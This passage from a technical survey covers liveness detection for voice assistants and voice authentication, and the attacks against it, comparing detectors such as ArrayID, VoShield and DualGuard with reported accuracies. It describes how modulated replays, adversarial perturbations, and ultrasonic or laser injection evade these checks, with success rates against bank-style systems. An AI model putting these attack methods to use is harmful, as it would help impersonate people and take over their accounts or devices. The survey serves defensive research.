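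| Void, rebuilt by Meng and colleagues, part of ReMASC | 4 | Varied | 84.4% of decisions correct |

Void's 84.4% accuracy may be little better than that of a detector that called everything a replay. Replays make up 83% of the full ReMASC collection, though the part that Meng and colleagues used may have a different mix. Their version of Void may also perform worse than the original. When Ahmed and colleagues rebuilt a rival detector, they got an equal error rate of 12.7%, while its designers had reported 7.4%.

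*AuthGlass* (2025), a benchmark for voice checks on smart glasses, suggests that several detectors reached near-perfect accuracy by learning the particular loudspeaker used in the attack. These detectors did much worse on attacks they had not seen.

### The room changes the same spectrum

More training data would help with unfamiliar loudspeakers, but the room is a harder problem. Convolution in time is multiplication in frequency, so on a decibel scale each part of the path simply adds its own curve to the spectrum. If $V(f)$ is the voice as it leaves the mouth, a live command reaches the detector as

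$$Y_{\text{live}}(f) = V(f) + R(f) + M(f)$$

where $R$ is the effect of the room and $M$ that of the smart speaker's microphone. A replay in the same room arrives as

$$Y_{\text{replay}}(f) = V(f) + \big[M'(f) + R'(f) + L(f)\big] + R(f) + M(f)$$

where $M'$ and $R'$ are the attacker's microphone and the room of the first recording, and $L$ is the loudspeaker. This leaves out background noise and the loudspeaker's distortion, which don't simply add a curve.

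The detector needs the part in square brackets but receives only the total. A live voice in a second room would give the same total if that room's effect equaled $R$ plus the part in brackets. An exact match is unlikely, but a rough one is enough to cause a mistake if the detector reduces the spectrum to 97 numbers, or to one.

The four-band example shows how this could happen. Carpets, curtains and sofas absorb high frequencies more than low ones. Suppose the path to the smart speaker lets through all the power in the lowest band but only 60%, 30% and 15% in the others. The phone's 30, 25, 25 and 20 units arrive as 30, 15, 7.5 and 3, and $\rho$ falls from almost 1 to 0.95, about two-thirds of the way to the live voice's 0.93. In a bare room with hard walls, a live voice can look more like a phone. Meng and colleagues found that the spectra of both live and replayed speech changed drastically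 when they moved the microphones to another room.

Sub-bass detection has some protection because a room can strengthen or weaken a voice's frequencies but cannot add new ones. Background noise can add them, and a refrigerator or passing traffic produces plenty of energy below 80 hertz. The noise filter is supposed to remove this energy, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that the filter needs to know the background noise in advance, so an attacker could defeat the check by controlling that noise. An attacker can also correct the sound's spectrum before playing it.

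A liveness check can also help stop a television from waking a smart speaker by accident. Le, Gilberton and Duong list this as one use for telling live speech from loudspeaker speech in the home. Even a check that misses some television speech would help, provided it rarely refuses the owner. Ahmed and colleagues suggest asking for a spoken password when Void flags speech as coming from a loudspeaker. This would make a false refusal less annoying, but an attacker who had recorded the password could replay it too.

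## Detecting a loudspeaker with several microphones or extra sensors

A detector with one microphone struggles because the room and the source both shape the same spectrum. With a second microphone, it can subtract one recording from the other. As before, the effects of the room and the microphone add to the source's spectrum $V$ in decibels, but each microphone $i$ now has its own $R_i$ and $M_i$. The source, whether a person or a loudspeaker, also sends its sound out unevenly, which adds $D_i$ in the direction of microphone $i$. The difference between the two recordings is

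$$Y_1 - Y_2 = (D_1 - D_2) + (R_1 - R_2) + (M_1 - M_2)$$

The words and the volume are the same at both microphones, so they cancel. A loudspeaker's uneven frequency response also cancels, along with any correction an attacker makes to hide it. The only evidence left about the source is $D_1 - D_2$, which depends on its directivity, meaning how much louder it is in some directions than in others.

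A sound source much smaller than the wavelength spreads sound almost evenly, while a larger one sends more of it forwards. In *The Catcher in the Field*, Yan, Long and colleagues (2019) estimate that the size of an adult's mouth, which opens to about 5 centimetres, affects this directivity mostly above 2,300 hertz. The head, which blocks sound going backwards, affects it from about 1,000 hertz. A loudspeaker's diaphragm and enclosure differ from a mouth and head in shape and material, so its directivity should differ from a person's even when it plays a perfect recording.

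### Two microphones on a phone

CaField, the detector that Yan and colleagues built on this idea, uses the microphones at the top and bottom of a phone. For each 20-millisecond slice of a command and each frequency, it computes

$$F(f) = \log \frac{y_1(f)}{y_2(f)}$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the sound pressures at the two microphones. A single speech sound gives an unstable result because the mouth changes shape from one sound to the next. The average over a command settles after about a second, whatever the sentence, and CaField compares that average with a statistical model of the phone's owner.

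Twenty people each gave ten commands to build CaField's model and forty to test it, once with the phone beside the head and once with it in front of them. The researchers replayed all the commands through eight loudspeakers, including a television, a laptop and an Amazon Echo. CaField's equal error rate was 0.85%. An ordinary speaker verification system without a liveness check accepted 65.4% of the replays.

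These results depend on a phone held close to the talker. If one microphone is 5 centimetres from the mouth and the other is 20, distance alone makes the nearer recording 12 decibels stronger. If the phone is 2 metres away and one microphone is 15 centimetres farther than the other, the gap is about 0.6 decibels. Both microphones are then in nearly the same direction from the mouth, so $D_1 - D_2$ also shrinks, and the room's echoes make up more of the sound.

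The user also has to return the phone to the same place each time, and the group advises against moving it more than 4 centimetres. One participant used CaField for 12 days after giving it commands on the first day only. With the phone beside the head, it rejected 13.3%, 10% and 3.3% of live commands on three of those days and none on the others. In a separate test, two people trained it in a meeting room and then used it in a toilet stall, where it rejected 18.4% of their commands.

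Other researchers found much higher error rates when they rebuilt CaField and tested it under less restricted conditions. In *VoShield*, Yang, Cui and Zheng tested it at half a metre without a fixed position, and it rejected 28% of live commands and accepted 8.3% of replays. Meng and colleagues measured 78% accuracy at 0.6 to 2.4 metres, on a set of recordings where labelling everything a replay would have been 69% accurate. CaField's designers had left long-range use to future work, so these figures mainly confirm that a smart speaker needs a different method.

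### A ring of microphones

Many smart speakers have their microphones in a ring. The third-generation Echo and the Google Home Max have six each. ArrayID, the detector that Meng and colleagues designed, measures how much the signal varies around the whole ring instead of comparing one pair. It starts from a simple model of how sound weakens on its way to microphone $k$:

$$y_k = C\, e^{-\alpha d_k}\, s$$

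Here $s$ is the sound at the source, $d_k$ is the distance to the microphone, $C$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ says how quickly the air absorbs the sound. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log y_k = \log C + \log s - \alpha d_k$$

The first two terms are the same for every microphone. Adding the same number to every value in a set does not change how spread out the values are, so these terms disappear from the standard deviation. What remains is the array fingerprint,

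$$A_F = \operatorname{std}\big(\log y_1, \ldots, \log y_N\big) = \alpha\, \sigma_d$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the $N$ distances. In the same model, CaField's ratio equals $-\alpha(d_1 - d_2)$, which changes whenever the talker moves around the device. The advantage of a ring is that $\sigma_d$ stays almost constant.

To see why, take a ring of radius $r$ and a source much farther away than that, at distance $L$ from the centre. If $\varphi_k$ is the angle between microphone $k$ and the direction of the source, then $d_k \approx L - r\cos\varphi_k$. With evenly spaced microphones the cosines average zero, and with three or more their squares average one half. So

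$$\sigma_d = \sqrt{\frac{r^2}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \cos^2 \varphi_k} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{2}}$$

For a ring of six evenly spaced microphones with a radius of 5 centimetres, the standard deviation of their distances from a person speaking is about 3.5 centimetres, whatever direction the voice comes from. If one microphone points straight at the person, the six distances differ from that of the ring's centre by −5, −2.5, −2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 5 centimetres. The squares of these differences add up to 75, and the square root of 75/6 is about 3.5. If the voice comes from midway between two microphones, the differences are about −4.3, −4.3, 0, 0, 4.3 and 4.3 centimetres, which give the same result.

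Two microphones on opposite sides of the ring do much worse. When the talker is in line with them, their relative distances are −5 and 5 centimetres, so $\sigma_d$ is 5. When the talker is the same distance from both, $\sigma_d$ is 0.

Meng and colleagues checked this in a simulation with the talker 1 to 3 metres away. The result was nearly constant at 3.38 centimetres for six microphones but ranged from 0 to 7.07 centimetres for two. The 7.07 comes from dividing by $N - 1$ instead of $N$, a common convention for small samples. The same convention would give about 3.9 for six microphones, which doesn't match their 3.38, but their argument depends only on the value staying constant.

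### What the derivation leaves out

The geometry explains why the fingerprint should be stable, but not why it should differ between a person and a loudspeaker. The sound $s$ cancels, and $\alpha$ is a property of the air at a given frequency. Meng and colleagues write $\alpha$ as a function of the source sound, which makes the fingerprint seem to identify the source. But in ordinary air, a voice and a recording of it lose the same share of their energy at 1,000 hertz.

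The absorption is also far too weak to measure at this scale. Air absorbs roughly 5 decibels per kilometre from a 1,000-hertz tone, or less than a thousandth of a decibel across the ring. The model also leaves out the weakening of sound as it spreads. Including this would give a standard deviation of about 0.3 decibels with the talker 1 metre away and 0.1 at 3 metres, again the same for a person and a loudspeaker.

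Any real difference must therefore come from what the model omits, mainly directivity and the room's echoes. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss attacks, noting that neither human vocal organs nor loudspeakers are really single points. A head and a loudspeaker box send different amounts of sound towards the walls, so the echoes that reach the ring may carry part of the difference. If so, the fingerprint might change with the room more than the derivation implies, and only tests can show how much.

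ArrayID also uses more than the fingerprint. It computes the standard deviation across microphones for blocks of time and frequency below 5,000 hertz, averages over time, smooths the result and reduces it to 40 numbers. It then adds a summary of how power builds up below 1,000 hertz, much like Void's, and cepstral features from two opposite microphones. A small neural network makes the decision from all of these features. Meng and colleagues do not report results for the fingerprint alone, so the accuracy figures are for the combination.

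### ArrayID's results

ArrayID is a 2022 system, although a copy of the paper appeared online in 2025. The paper gives the size of its data set as 32,780 recordings in most places, but as 38,720 once in the introduction. The smaller number is almost certainly right, because it is the sum of the 10,241 live and 22,539 replayed recordings in the results. The counts for individual participants also add up to within one of it, and swapping its 2 and 8 produces the larger number.

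The recordings came from 20 people at distances of 0.6 to 2.4 metres, and the replays from 14 phones, tablets, loudspeakers and laptops. Companies do not give researchers the raw sound from each microphone in a smart speaker, so the group used two development boards of similar size, one with six microphones and one with eight. They trained ArrayID on half the recordings and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

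The detector made the right decision 99.84% of the time, wrongly accepting 13 replays and refusing 40 live commands. At that false rejection rate of 0.39%, a household that gives twenty commands a day would have one refused about every two weeks. But the same people, loudspeakers and positions appeared in both halves of the data.

On the part of ReMASC recorded with circular arrays, 12,023 recordings from 40 people, ArrayID's accuracy was 97.78%, compared with 84.37% for Void and 82.44% for CaField. This is stronger evidence than the result on the group's own recordings, because other researchers made the collection and about half of this part was recorded outdoors or in a vehicle. Meng and colleagues report only accuracy here, so the share of live commands that ArrayID refused is unknown. If live speech made up 17% of this part, as it does in the whole collection, ArrayID could have refused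 anywhere from none of the live commands to about 13%, if every error was a refusal.

They then varied the conditions one at a time:

| Change from training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New distance, between 1.2 and 2.4 m | 99.4% to 99.7% |
| Talker facing another way | 99.3% or better |
| Talker walking | 98.2% |
| New room | 99.3% |
| White noise at 45 dB | 98.8% |
| White noise at 65 dB | 86.3% |

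All the replays in the tests in a new room and with the talker facing different ways came from one phone, a Xiaomi MIX2. In a separate test of individual loudspeakers, where ArrayID trained on only a tenth of the recordings, it accepted 0.05% of that phone's replays, compared with 4.1% from a Megaboom portable loudspeaker and 3.2% from a cheaper one by VicTsing. The new-room results might therefore have been worse with another loudspeaker. However, the Megaboom and the VicTsing replayed only one participant's voice, which may explain part of their higher rates.

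Noise at 65 decibels is roughly as loud as conversation and would be common in a kitchen or a living room with the television on. The noise in these tests came from a separate generator, so the tests do not cover a smart speaker playing its own music.

Speed is another obstacle. On a desktop computer, ArrayID took 0.12 seconds with six microphones and 0.38 seconds with eight. Both times exceed the 0.1-second limit that engineers gave Void's designers. Meng and colleagues expect ArrayID to run faster on a company's servers.

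### ArrayID against corrected replays

A modulated replay corrects for the loudspeaker's frequency response so that the microphone receives nearly the original voice. The correction should not change ArrayID's fingerprint, since it affects every microphone alike. In tests by Meng and colleagues, ArrayID caught 100% of 1,990 modulated replays made with an Amazon Echo Plus, 92.7% of 1,791 made with an iPad and 97.3% of 1,994 made with a Xiaomi Mi 9 phone.

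ArrayID had caught every ordinary replay from the iPad and all but 0.8% from the Mi 9, even with the smaller training set. The correction therefore seems to have helped the attacker on those two devices, probably because ArrayID also uses features taken directly from the spectrum, which the correction imitates. Yang and colleagues criticise ArrayID for using these features.

ArrayID also detected all 100 attempts with garbled commands meant to fool speech recognition and all 100 with sounds meant to fool speaker verification. Meng and colleagues explain this by saying that these attacks add subtle noise that can't reproduce a person's fingerprint. A simpler explanation is that every sound came out of a loudspeaker. By the Wilson interval, 100 detections in 100 attempts are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 96%.

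### A mouth that opens and closes

VoShield, by Yang and colleagues, distinguishes people from loudspeakers by how the directivity of their sound changes over time. A person's mouth opens and closes during a command, so its directivity keeps changing, while a loudspeaker's diaphragm stays the same size. The ratio between two microphones' signals at each frequency should therefore fluctuate for a person and stay steady for a loudspeaker.

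VoShield divides the first second of a command into overlapping 50-millisecond slices and subtracts one microphone's spectrogram from another's. Sound from a loudspeaker produces horizontal stripes in the result, because the difference at a given frequency barely changes from slice to slice. A person's speech produces a much more irregular pattern. A neural network then detects the stripes. VoShield uses four microphone pairs pointing in different directions, because a pair in line with the talker gives a constant ratio however the mouth moves.

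Yang and colleagues collected about 13,000 recordings from 12 people and four loudspeakers, including a phone and a soundbar, in a meeting room. VoShield was right 98.2% of the time, with an equal error rate of 2%. Playing the replays at twice the normal speed did not help them evade detection.

Its accuracy fell from 98.9% at half a metre to 92.9% at 3 metres and 89.1% at 4 metres, where the equal error rate was 10.3%. Accuracy falls with distance because the array is small. Two microphones 5 centimetres apart are separated by nearly 6 degrees as seen from a mouth half a metre away. At 4 metres the separation is less than 1 degree, so changes in the mouth's directivity affect both microphones almost equally.

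Accuracy also fell to 91.5% when people spoke from a metre away with their backs to the device, because the microphones then received mostly reflected sound. Yang and colleagues suggest giving sensitive commands from close by, which is reasonable for payments but less so for a device that people bought to use from across the room. They concede that an attacker could defeat VoShield by shaking the loudspeaker or changing the size of its opening. A hacked television cannot do either, so this weakness matters mainly when the attacker is in the room.

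### People the detector has never heard

Array detectors work less well for people whose voices were missing from the training data, such as guests.

| Detector | Microphones | Distance in tests | Accuracy, familiar people | Accuracy, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaField | 2, on a phone | Usually 15 to 30 cm in front | 99.2% | Owner must enrol |
| ArrayID | 6 or 8, in a ring | 0.6 to 2.4 m | 99.8% | 93.0% |
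| VoShield | 4, in a ring | 0.5 to 4 m | 98.2% | 86.2% |

For the last column, the experimenters left one person out of the training data, tested on that person and repeated this for everybody. The column gives averages, but accuracy varied widely between people. ArrayID was more than 95% accurate for 11 of the 20 people but only 74.5% accurate for one. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to pauses, rhythm and mouth shape, which differ between people and still affect VoShield's measurements. Either detector could presumably work well for a household's regular members but keep rejecting one of their friends.

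Both groups tried to reduce how much speech new users must record. Two minutes of live speech raised VoShield's average for a new person from 86.2% to 90.1%. ArrayID reached 99.14% accuracy when each person recorded an average of 51 commands, which takes under three minutes, but its training data also included replays of those same people. When it trained on only live recordings of a person, plus replays of other participants, it still caught 99.68% of that person's replays. That test does not show how many of the person's live commands it refused.

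Meng and colleagues suggest collecting the samples during everyday use, so that users don't need an enrolment session. They acknowledge that an attacker could then gradually make the detector less accurate by feeding the device misleading sounds.

### Listening for a moving mouth

A device can also send out a signal of its own and look for a talking person in the reflections. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *A Continuous Liveness Detection for Voice Authentication on Smart Devices*, describe VoiceGesture, which plays a steady 20,000-hertz tone, at the edge of human hearing, through the device's own loudspeaker. Lips, tongue and jaw reflect the tone, and their movement shifts its frequency. For a surface moving at speed $v$, the shift is about

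$$\Delta f = \frac{2 v \cos\beta}{c}\, f_0$$

where $f_0$ is the frequency of the tone, $c$ is the speed of sound and $\beta$ is the angle between the movement and the direction of the device. A lip moving straight towards the device at 10 centimetres a second raises the reflected tone by about 12 hertz. A talking mouth has several parts moving at different speeds and angles, so it spreads the tone over a range of frequencies. A loudspeaker's diaphragm only moves back and forth, and its reflections look much simpler.

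In tests with 21 people, three types of phone and a smart speaker, VoiceGesture was over 99% accurate for a fixed phrase and about 98% for free speech. It needs no new hardware, but it compares the reflections with a profile that the user has to record first, and its range is about a metre. An attacker could try to fool it by mouthing the words while a loudspeaker plays them, but someone would again have to be in the room. Yang and colleagues object that babies and pets can hear high-frequency tones like the one it plays.

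Other systems use reflected sound for simpler checks, which should extend their range. EchoSafe sends out a pulse when it receives a command and checks whether a person is in the room. That would block commands from a television in an empty house, but not while its owner is watching it. Another system uses sonar to find the user's direction, which should catch a television on the other side of the room but might miss one directly behind the user.

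Wi-Fi signals can replace the tone, because a moving mouth and chest disturb them too. WiVo uses them to detect mouth movements, and REVOLT uses them to detect breathing. Neither requires the user to wear anything, but both need Wi-Fi equipment that can measure very small disturbances. Other people moving in the room would also disturb the signal, so both systems probably work best when the person speaking is near the equipment and nobody else is around.

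### Magnets, wearables and glasses

Most loudspeakers contain a magnet, so they produce a magnetic field, and a mouth does not. Many phones can measure this field with the magnetometer they use for the compass. The measurement doesn't depend on the room's acoustics or the quality of the recording, so a better loudspeaker would not necessarily help an attacker.

Magnetic detection works poorly at a distance because the field of a small magnet falls with roughly the cube of the distance. At 2 metres it is about 8,000 times weaker than at 10 centimetres, so a smart speaker could not measure the field of a television across the living room. On a phone, the user has to cooperate, and Yan and colleagues note that one such system requires moving the phone in a particular way.

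Wearable sensors avoid the distance problem because they stay with the person. VAuth uses a wearable sensor to measure the body's vibrations during speech, and other systems use earbuds to measure air pressure or body sounds in the ear canal. The smart speaker can be anywhere in the house, provided it can compare the wearable's signal with the command it received. This comparison would also reject a command played by a television while the wearer sits silently in front of it, because the wearer's body produces no matching vibration. A presence check could accept that command.

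The drawback is that everyone who gives commands has to wear the sensor. Few people keep earbuds in all evening, and a guest without them couldn't turn on the light by voice. A manufacturer could require the sensor only for risky commands, such as unlocking the door.

Smart glasses suit such a check better because their microphones stay at a fixed, short distance from the wearer's mouth, which CaField users must maintain by hand. AuthGlass shows that even on glasses, detectors can fail on loudspeakers they were not trained on. A check on the glasses protects only commands given through them, unless the smart speaker also uses the result.

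| Evidence | What the user must do | Across a room? |
|---|---|---|
| Reflections of a 20,000-hertz tone | Record a profile and stay within about 1 m | No |
| Wi-Fi disturbances | Have suitable equipment nearby | Unclear |
| Magnetic field of the loudspeaker | Hold a phone close to the source of the sound | No |
| Body vibration or ear-canal pressure | Wear the sensor | Yes, with a link to the smart speaker |
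| Camera | Stay in view, in good light | Only with a clear view |
| Spoken challenge | Repeat a new phrase each time | Yes |

### Asking for a new phrase

A spoken challenge needs no hardware beyond the microphones. The assistant asks the user to repeat a newly chosen phrase, so an earlier recording will not contain the right words. Zhang and colleagues consider this method cumbersome, but say that commercial providers of voice authentication relied mainly on it in 2021. It would be tiresome before routine requests, such as asking for the weather, but reasonable before a bank transfer.

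The challenge shows only that the answer is new, and a loudspeaker can also play a new answer. Yan and colleagues point out that an attacker with speech synthesis can produce any sentence in the victim's voice in real time. The attacker would have to hear the challenge and answer before the assistant times out. A pre-recorded video cannot do that, but someone who controls a device in the room with both a microphone and a loudspeaker, such as a hacked phone or television, might.

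## Attacks that make a loudspeaker pass as a person

Researchers usually test a liveness check by playing ordinary recordings to it. An attacker who expects the check can alter a recording before playing it, and detectors that rely on the sound's spectrum are especially easy to fool this way.

### Cancelling the loudspeaker's mark

A replay differs from a live voice in the same room by three curves in the spectrum: the attacker's microphone $M'$, the room of the first recording $R'$ and the loudspeaker $L$. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *When the Differences in Frequency Domain are Compensated*, argue that the loudspeaker's curve matters far more than the effects of recording. They change the recording by the opposite of that curve before playing it, so the smart speaker receives

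$$Y_{\text{mod}}(f) = V(f) + \big[M'(f) + R'(f) + L(f) - L(f)\big] + R(f) + M(f)$$

and the loudspeaker's curve drops out. They call this a modulated replay. The attacker has to know how the loudspeaker responds, but Wang and colleagues think an estimate from the same or a similar model would do. If so, someone who hacks a television would not need to visit the house.

Cancellation cannot remove the sub-bass that a vibrating enclosure adds, because that energy isn't in the recording. But the detector measures sub-bass as a share of total energy, so restoring the voice's lost bass lowers that share. Suppose a small loudspeaker produces 20 units of sub-bass energy and 45 units in the rest of the range, a share of 0.31. Raising the 45 units to the voice's original 90 lowers the share to 20/110, or 0.18, which is much closer to the live voice's 0.10.

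The test ran over the air in a quiet laboratory. Six devices, including an iPhone, a Bose portable loudspeaker and a Samsung television, each played 222 recordings in two versions, modulated and uncorrected. A separate digital recorder captured the sound. The group tested its own detector, DualGuard, and eight published detectors that it had rebuilt.

| Evidence the detector uses | Accuracy on ordinary replays | Accuracy on modulated replays |
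|---|---|---|
| Constant-Q cepstrum (CQCC) | 90% to 96% | 2% to 8% |
| Cepstrum as in speech recognisers | 89% to 93% | 16% to 30% |
| Linear-prediction cepstrum | 86% to 91% | 8% to 19% |
| Wavelet-based cepstrum | 87% to 100% | 36% to 59% |
| Energy in separate frequency bands | 84% to 90% | 0% to 11% |
| High-frequency part of CQCC | 90% to 94% | 12% to 39% |
| Frequency modulation | 89% to 96% | 5% to 35% |
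| Sub-bass share | 97% to 99% | 5% to 8% |
| DualGuard | 89% to 91% | 98% to 100% |

The ranges run from the worst device to the best. The sub-bass check was the most accurate of the eight on ordinary replays, but it missed more than 90% of modulated replays. The wavelet method held up best. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its use of some timing information as well as the strength of each frequency.

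Retraining on modulated replays is not an easy fix. Wang and colleagues trained a model on frequency features from live speech, ordinary replays and modulated replays, but its accuracy was only 63% because the spectra had become too similar.

The original tests of modulated replay included neither a commercial smart speaker nor a detector that compares signals from several microphones. ArrayID, a detector of that kind, caught most modulated replays in its designers' tests.

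### Ripples in the waveform

DualGuard looks for ringing, the small, rapid ripples that a modulated replay leaves in the recorded waveform. The ripples appear because a loudspeaker changes the strength of each frequency and also shifts its timing slightly, and the modulated replay corrects only the strength. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can measure the timing shifts accurately enough to cancel them.

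To find the ripples, DualGuard counts local extremes. A sample $y_i$ is a local extreme if it is the highest or lowest of the samples within $r$ steps on either side. For a recording of $n$ samples, the proportion of such points is

$$E_r = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\Big\{\, i : y_i = \max_{|j-i| \le r} y_j \;\text{ or }\; y_i = \min_{|j-i| \le r} y_j \Big\}$$

A smooth crest might have the values 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.2, 4.1 and 4.0. With $r = 1$, only one of the five inner samples is an extreme. A ripple that alternately adds and subtracts 0.1 changes the values to 4.1, 4.0, 4.3, 4.2, 4.3, 4.0 and 4.1, which makes all five inner samples extremes. Over wide windows the two waveforms look alike again. DualGuard therefore computes the proportion of samples that are extremes for every $r$ from 1 to 20 and gives the 20 numbers to a classifier.

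A command must also pass DualGuard's second check, which catches ordinary replays. Much like Void, this check measures how power builds up from low frequencies to high ones, but it reduces the cumulative curve to its average height. A live voice with cumulative shares of 0.70, 0.90, 0.97 and 1.00 averages 0.89, while a replay through a phone with shares of 0.30, 0.55, 0.80 and 1.00 averages 0.66. DualGuard classed sounds below a threshold of 0.817 as replays.

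Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical proof that every replay must either ring or distort the spectrum. It is less certain that a product could measure the ringing. Detection accuracy on modulated replays was about 98% when the recorder took 96,000 samples a second, but around 85% at 44,100, the lowest rate they tried. A smart speaker would probably have to run the check itself, before it reduces the sound to the 16,000 samples a second that recognisers commonly take.

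Background noise also produces local extremes. In the noisiest test, speech was 40 decibels above the noise, and accuracy fell by 3.2% on average. Noise at a ten-thousandth of the speech's power is still very quiet, so the test is weak evidence of how the checks would perform in a kitchen with a fan running. The two checks also refused up to 8% and 5% of live speech. If both refused that much, on different commands, a household would have about one command in eight refused.

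None of the modulated replays in these tests was designed to hide the ringing, so DualGuard was not tested against an adaptive attack. Wang and colleagues accept that an attacker might reduce the ripples, but reply that DualGuard counts extremes of any size. That argument is reasonable in a quiet room but less so where noise is larger than the ripples.

### Attacking the detector itself

An attacker can also treat the detector as one more neural network to fool. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2021) does this to the kind of voice authentication that banks use. These systems combine speaker verification with a countermeasure, a classifier that separates recordings of people from synthetic speech. They may also require the caller to repeat a new phrase.

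The attacker synthesises the phrase in the victim's voice, then adds a perturbation that makes the countermeasure accept it while the verifier still recognises the victim. The attacker sends the audio as a file through the bank's app or a phone call. Because no loudspeaker is involved, the results concern weaknesses in classifiers and apply only indirectly to liveness detection on a smart speaker.

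One study tested 20,000 synthetic clips from the ASVspoof 2019 data. Without perturbations, 72% of the clips got past the verifier alone, but at most 3.9% got past a verifier and a countermeasure together. The study then added perturbations built on stand-in models whose architecture and training data differed from the target's. With these, the best success rates against the three countermeasures, each paired with the verifier, were 93.6%, 73.5% and 34.1%.

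Kassis and Hengartner got the 93.6% with a perturbation optimised only to make the clip match the victim's voice more closely on a stand-in verifier, without accounting for the countermeasure. They think this also removed traces of the synthesis. Larger perturbations didn't always help. Against the most resistant countermeasure, success fell from 34% to 5% as they allowed more change, probably because the perturbation fitted the stand-in too closely.

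Listeners had trouble telling the perturbed clips from the synthetic originals. About 20 people heard a perturbed clip and its original, then one of the two again, and correctly identified which one was repeated 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Three attempts, or six

Banks lock an account after a few failed attempts, so an attack that needs thousands of queries is useless against them. Building perturbations on a stand-in model avoids those queries, but Kassis and Hengartner, in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), found that perturbations built against one countermeasure transferred too poorly to others to be practical. They instead altered synthetic speech to remove features that distinguish it from recorded speech and that many countermeasures probably rely on, such as unnaturally empty silences. This took about four seconds per clip and no queries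 to the target.

The tests covered 14 countermeasures, five speaker verifiers and two commercial speech recognisers that check the phrase. The table gives the success rates after three and six attempts for four of the countermeasures, with two of the verifiers.

| Countermeasure | With Amazon's Voice ID | With an x-vector verifier |
|---|---|---|
| MCG | 72%, then 92% | 92%, then 99% |
| AASIST | 30%, then 51% | 51%, then 76% |
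| Based on wav2vec 2.0 | 9%, then 16% | 24%, then 43% |
| LCNN | 5%, then 10% | 39%, then 63% |

Kassis and Hengartner highlight the 99% figure and call a pair that let through 8% after three attempts the strongest. In their own results, however, LCNN with Voice ID was stronger, at 5%. Voice ID had no countermeasure of its own when they ran the tests, and they did not evaluate the one Amazon has since added.

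Nobody observed six attempts in a row. Kassis and Hengartner measured how often a single clip passed the verifier and the countermeasure, multiplied by 0.86 for the speech recogniser, and calculated success after $n$ attempts as

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

where $p$ is the chance for one attempt. This assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose $p$ averages 50% because half the victims are always easy to impersonate and the other half never are. The formula gives 98% after six attempts, but the attacker would still succeed against only half the victims. Some voices probably are harder to imitate than others, so the six-attempt figures are likely to be too high.

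Kassis and Hengartner also selected the 474 clips by listening to a few thousand synthetic ones and keeping those that sounded good enough, which fits an attacker with a good speech synthesiser. Their human test went less well than the 2021 one. When asked whether an altered clip and a real recording came from the same person, 50% of participants said the speakers were different, compared with 30% for synthetic clips without the alterations.

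Attempts to defend against this attack show how much the countermeasures depended on incidental cues. Removing the silences from every recording should have deprived the attacker of one cue, but it left a countermeasure with an equal error rate of 24% even without an attack. Another defence, which ignored everything above 4,000 hertz, cut acceptance of ordinary synthetic speech to 0.6%, but 11% of the attack's clips still got past it in a single attempt.

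HVAC, a 2021 attack, targets a different kind of classifier, one that detects garbled commands people cannot understand. It lets such commands evade the classifier while a speech recogniser still transcribes them. The sounds would still come from a loudspeaker, so a liveness check could catch them.

### Telephone lines

Compression on a phone call removes some of the detail in a perturbation. In 2021, Kassis and Hengartner simulated a call by compressing the clips with Opus, a common format for internet calls, and dropping 2% of the data. They used larger perturbations than the ones that had worked best without the call. Their highest success rate was 37.2%, compared with 5.8% for unaltered synthetic speech on the same system.

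The 2023 test placed real calls to a server on Amazon's call-centre service. Only eight countermeasures worked acceptably on telephone audio, and the attack fooled them 6% to 57% of the time in one attempt, compared with 1.5% to 14% for unaltered synthetic speech. The hardest to fool was the countermeasure based on wav2vec 2.0, trained on recordings with added noise. These rates are for the countermeasures without the speaker verifier.

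Synthetic speech played by a loudspeaker in a living room picks up real echoes and background noise on its way to the microphone, so the room would supply some of the cues that an attacker on a phone line has to forge. The loudspeaker would also leave its own traces in the sound, which could help a detector, but these countermeasures never had to look for them. Kassis and Hengartner left over-the-air tests to future work, and they used neither a smart speaker nor a detector with several microphones.

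### What the attackers concede

Perturbing an audio file does not produce a moving mouth, and Kassis and Hengartner accept that their 2021 attack would fail against checks for physical signs of a person speaking. They name VoiceGesture, which uses sound to detect a moving mouth; VoiceLive, which uses a phone's two microphones to locate where in the mouth each sound forms; and EchoVib, which analyzes the vibrations that replayed speech causes.

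That concession is less useful for a smart speaker than for a phone. Wang and colleagues point out that VoiceLive and VoiceGesture work well only when the microphone is close to the user's mouth. In 2023, Kassis and Hengartner called such checks much less practical because their results depend on the device and the position of its sensors. They also noted that a bank has to serve people calling from landlines, which have none of the sensors. A smart speaker's manufacturer at least controls the hardware, and a ring of microphones is the closest substitute that works across a room.

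### Distance, ultrasound and light

An attacker can choose a position where the detector is weak. VoShield made more errors at greater distances, and ArrayID was not tested across a large room. The far side of a large room suits an ordinary replay better than an adversarial example, because a replay can be played louder to cover the distance, while an adversarial example loses its effect as echoes build up.

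Some attacks make no audible sound. DolphinAttack shifts a command into ultrasound, which people cannot hear but which a microphone's imperfections turn back into an audible-range signal. Other attacks send commands to microphones on a laser beam. A detector designed for speech that crosses the room as ordinary sound may not have been trained on such signals, though a body-worn sensor would still reject the command. A laser aimed at one microphone should also leave the others nearly silent, which an array could detect. EarArray defends against ultrasound by comparing how strongly the signal reaches each microphone in an array.

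*SUAD* (2025) defends against ultrasonic attacks by jamming the injected command. The device plays a faint ultrasonic perturbation, which doesn't disturb the owner's commands in normal use because it stays far above the range of speech. When an attacker's ultrasound arrives, the two signals mix in the microphone. This shifts the perturbation down into the speech range, where it corrupts the injected command. An attack can begin at any moment and use any of several frequencies, so the perturbation has to work without being aligned to the command. It is therefore a universal adversarial perturbation, used here for defence. It would presumably do nothing against laser attacks, which contain no ultrasound for it to mix with.

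## Attacks that use a live person's voice

Most of the attacks described so far come entirely out of a loudspeaker, which gives a liveness check something to detect. An attacker can also wait until someone talks to the smart speaker and play a perturbation over the voice. The microphone then records

$$y = v * h_v + \delta * h_\delta + w$$

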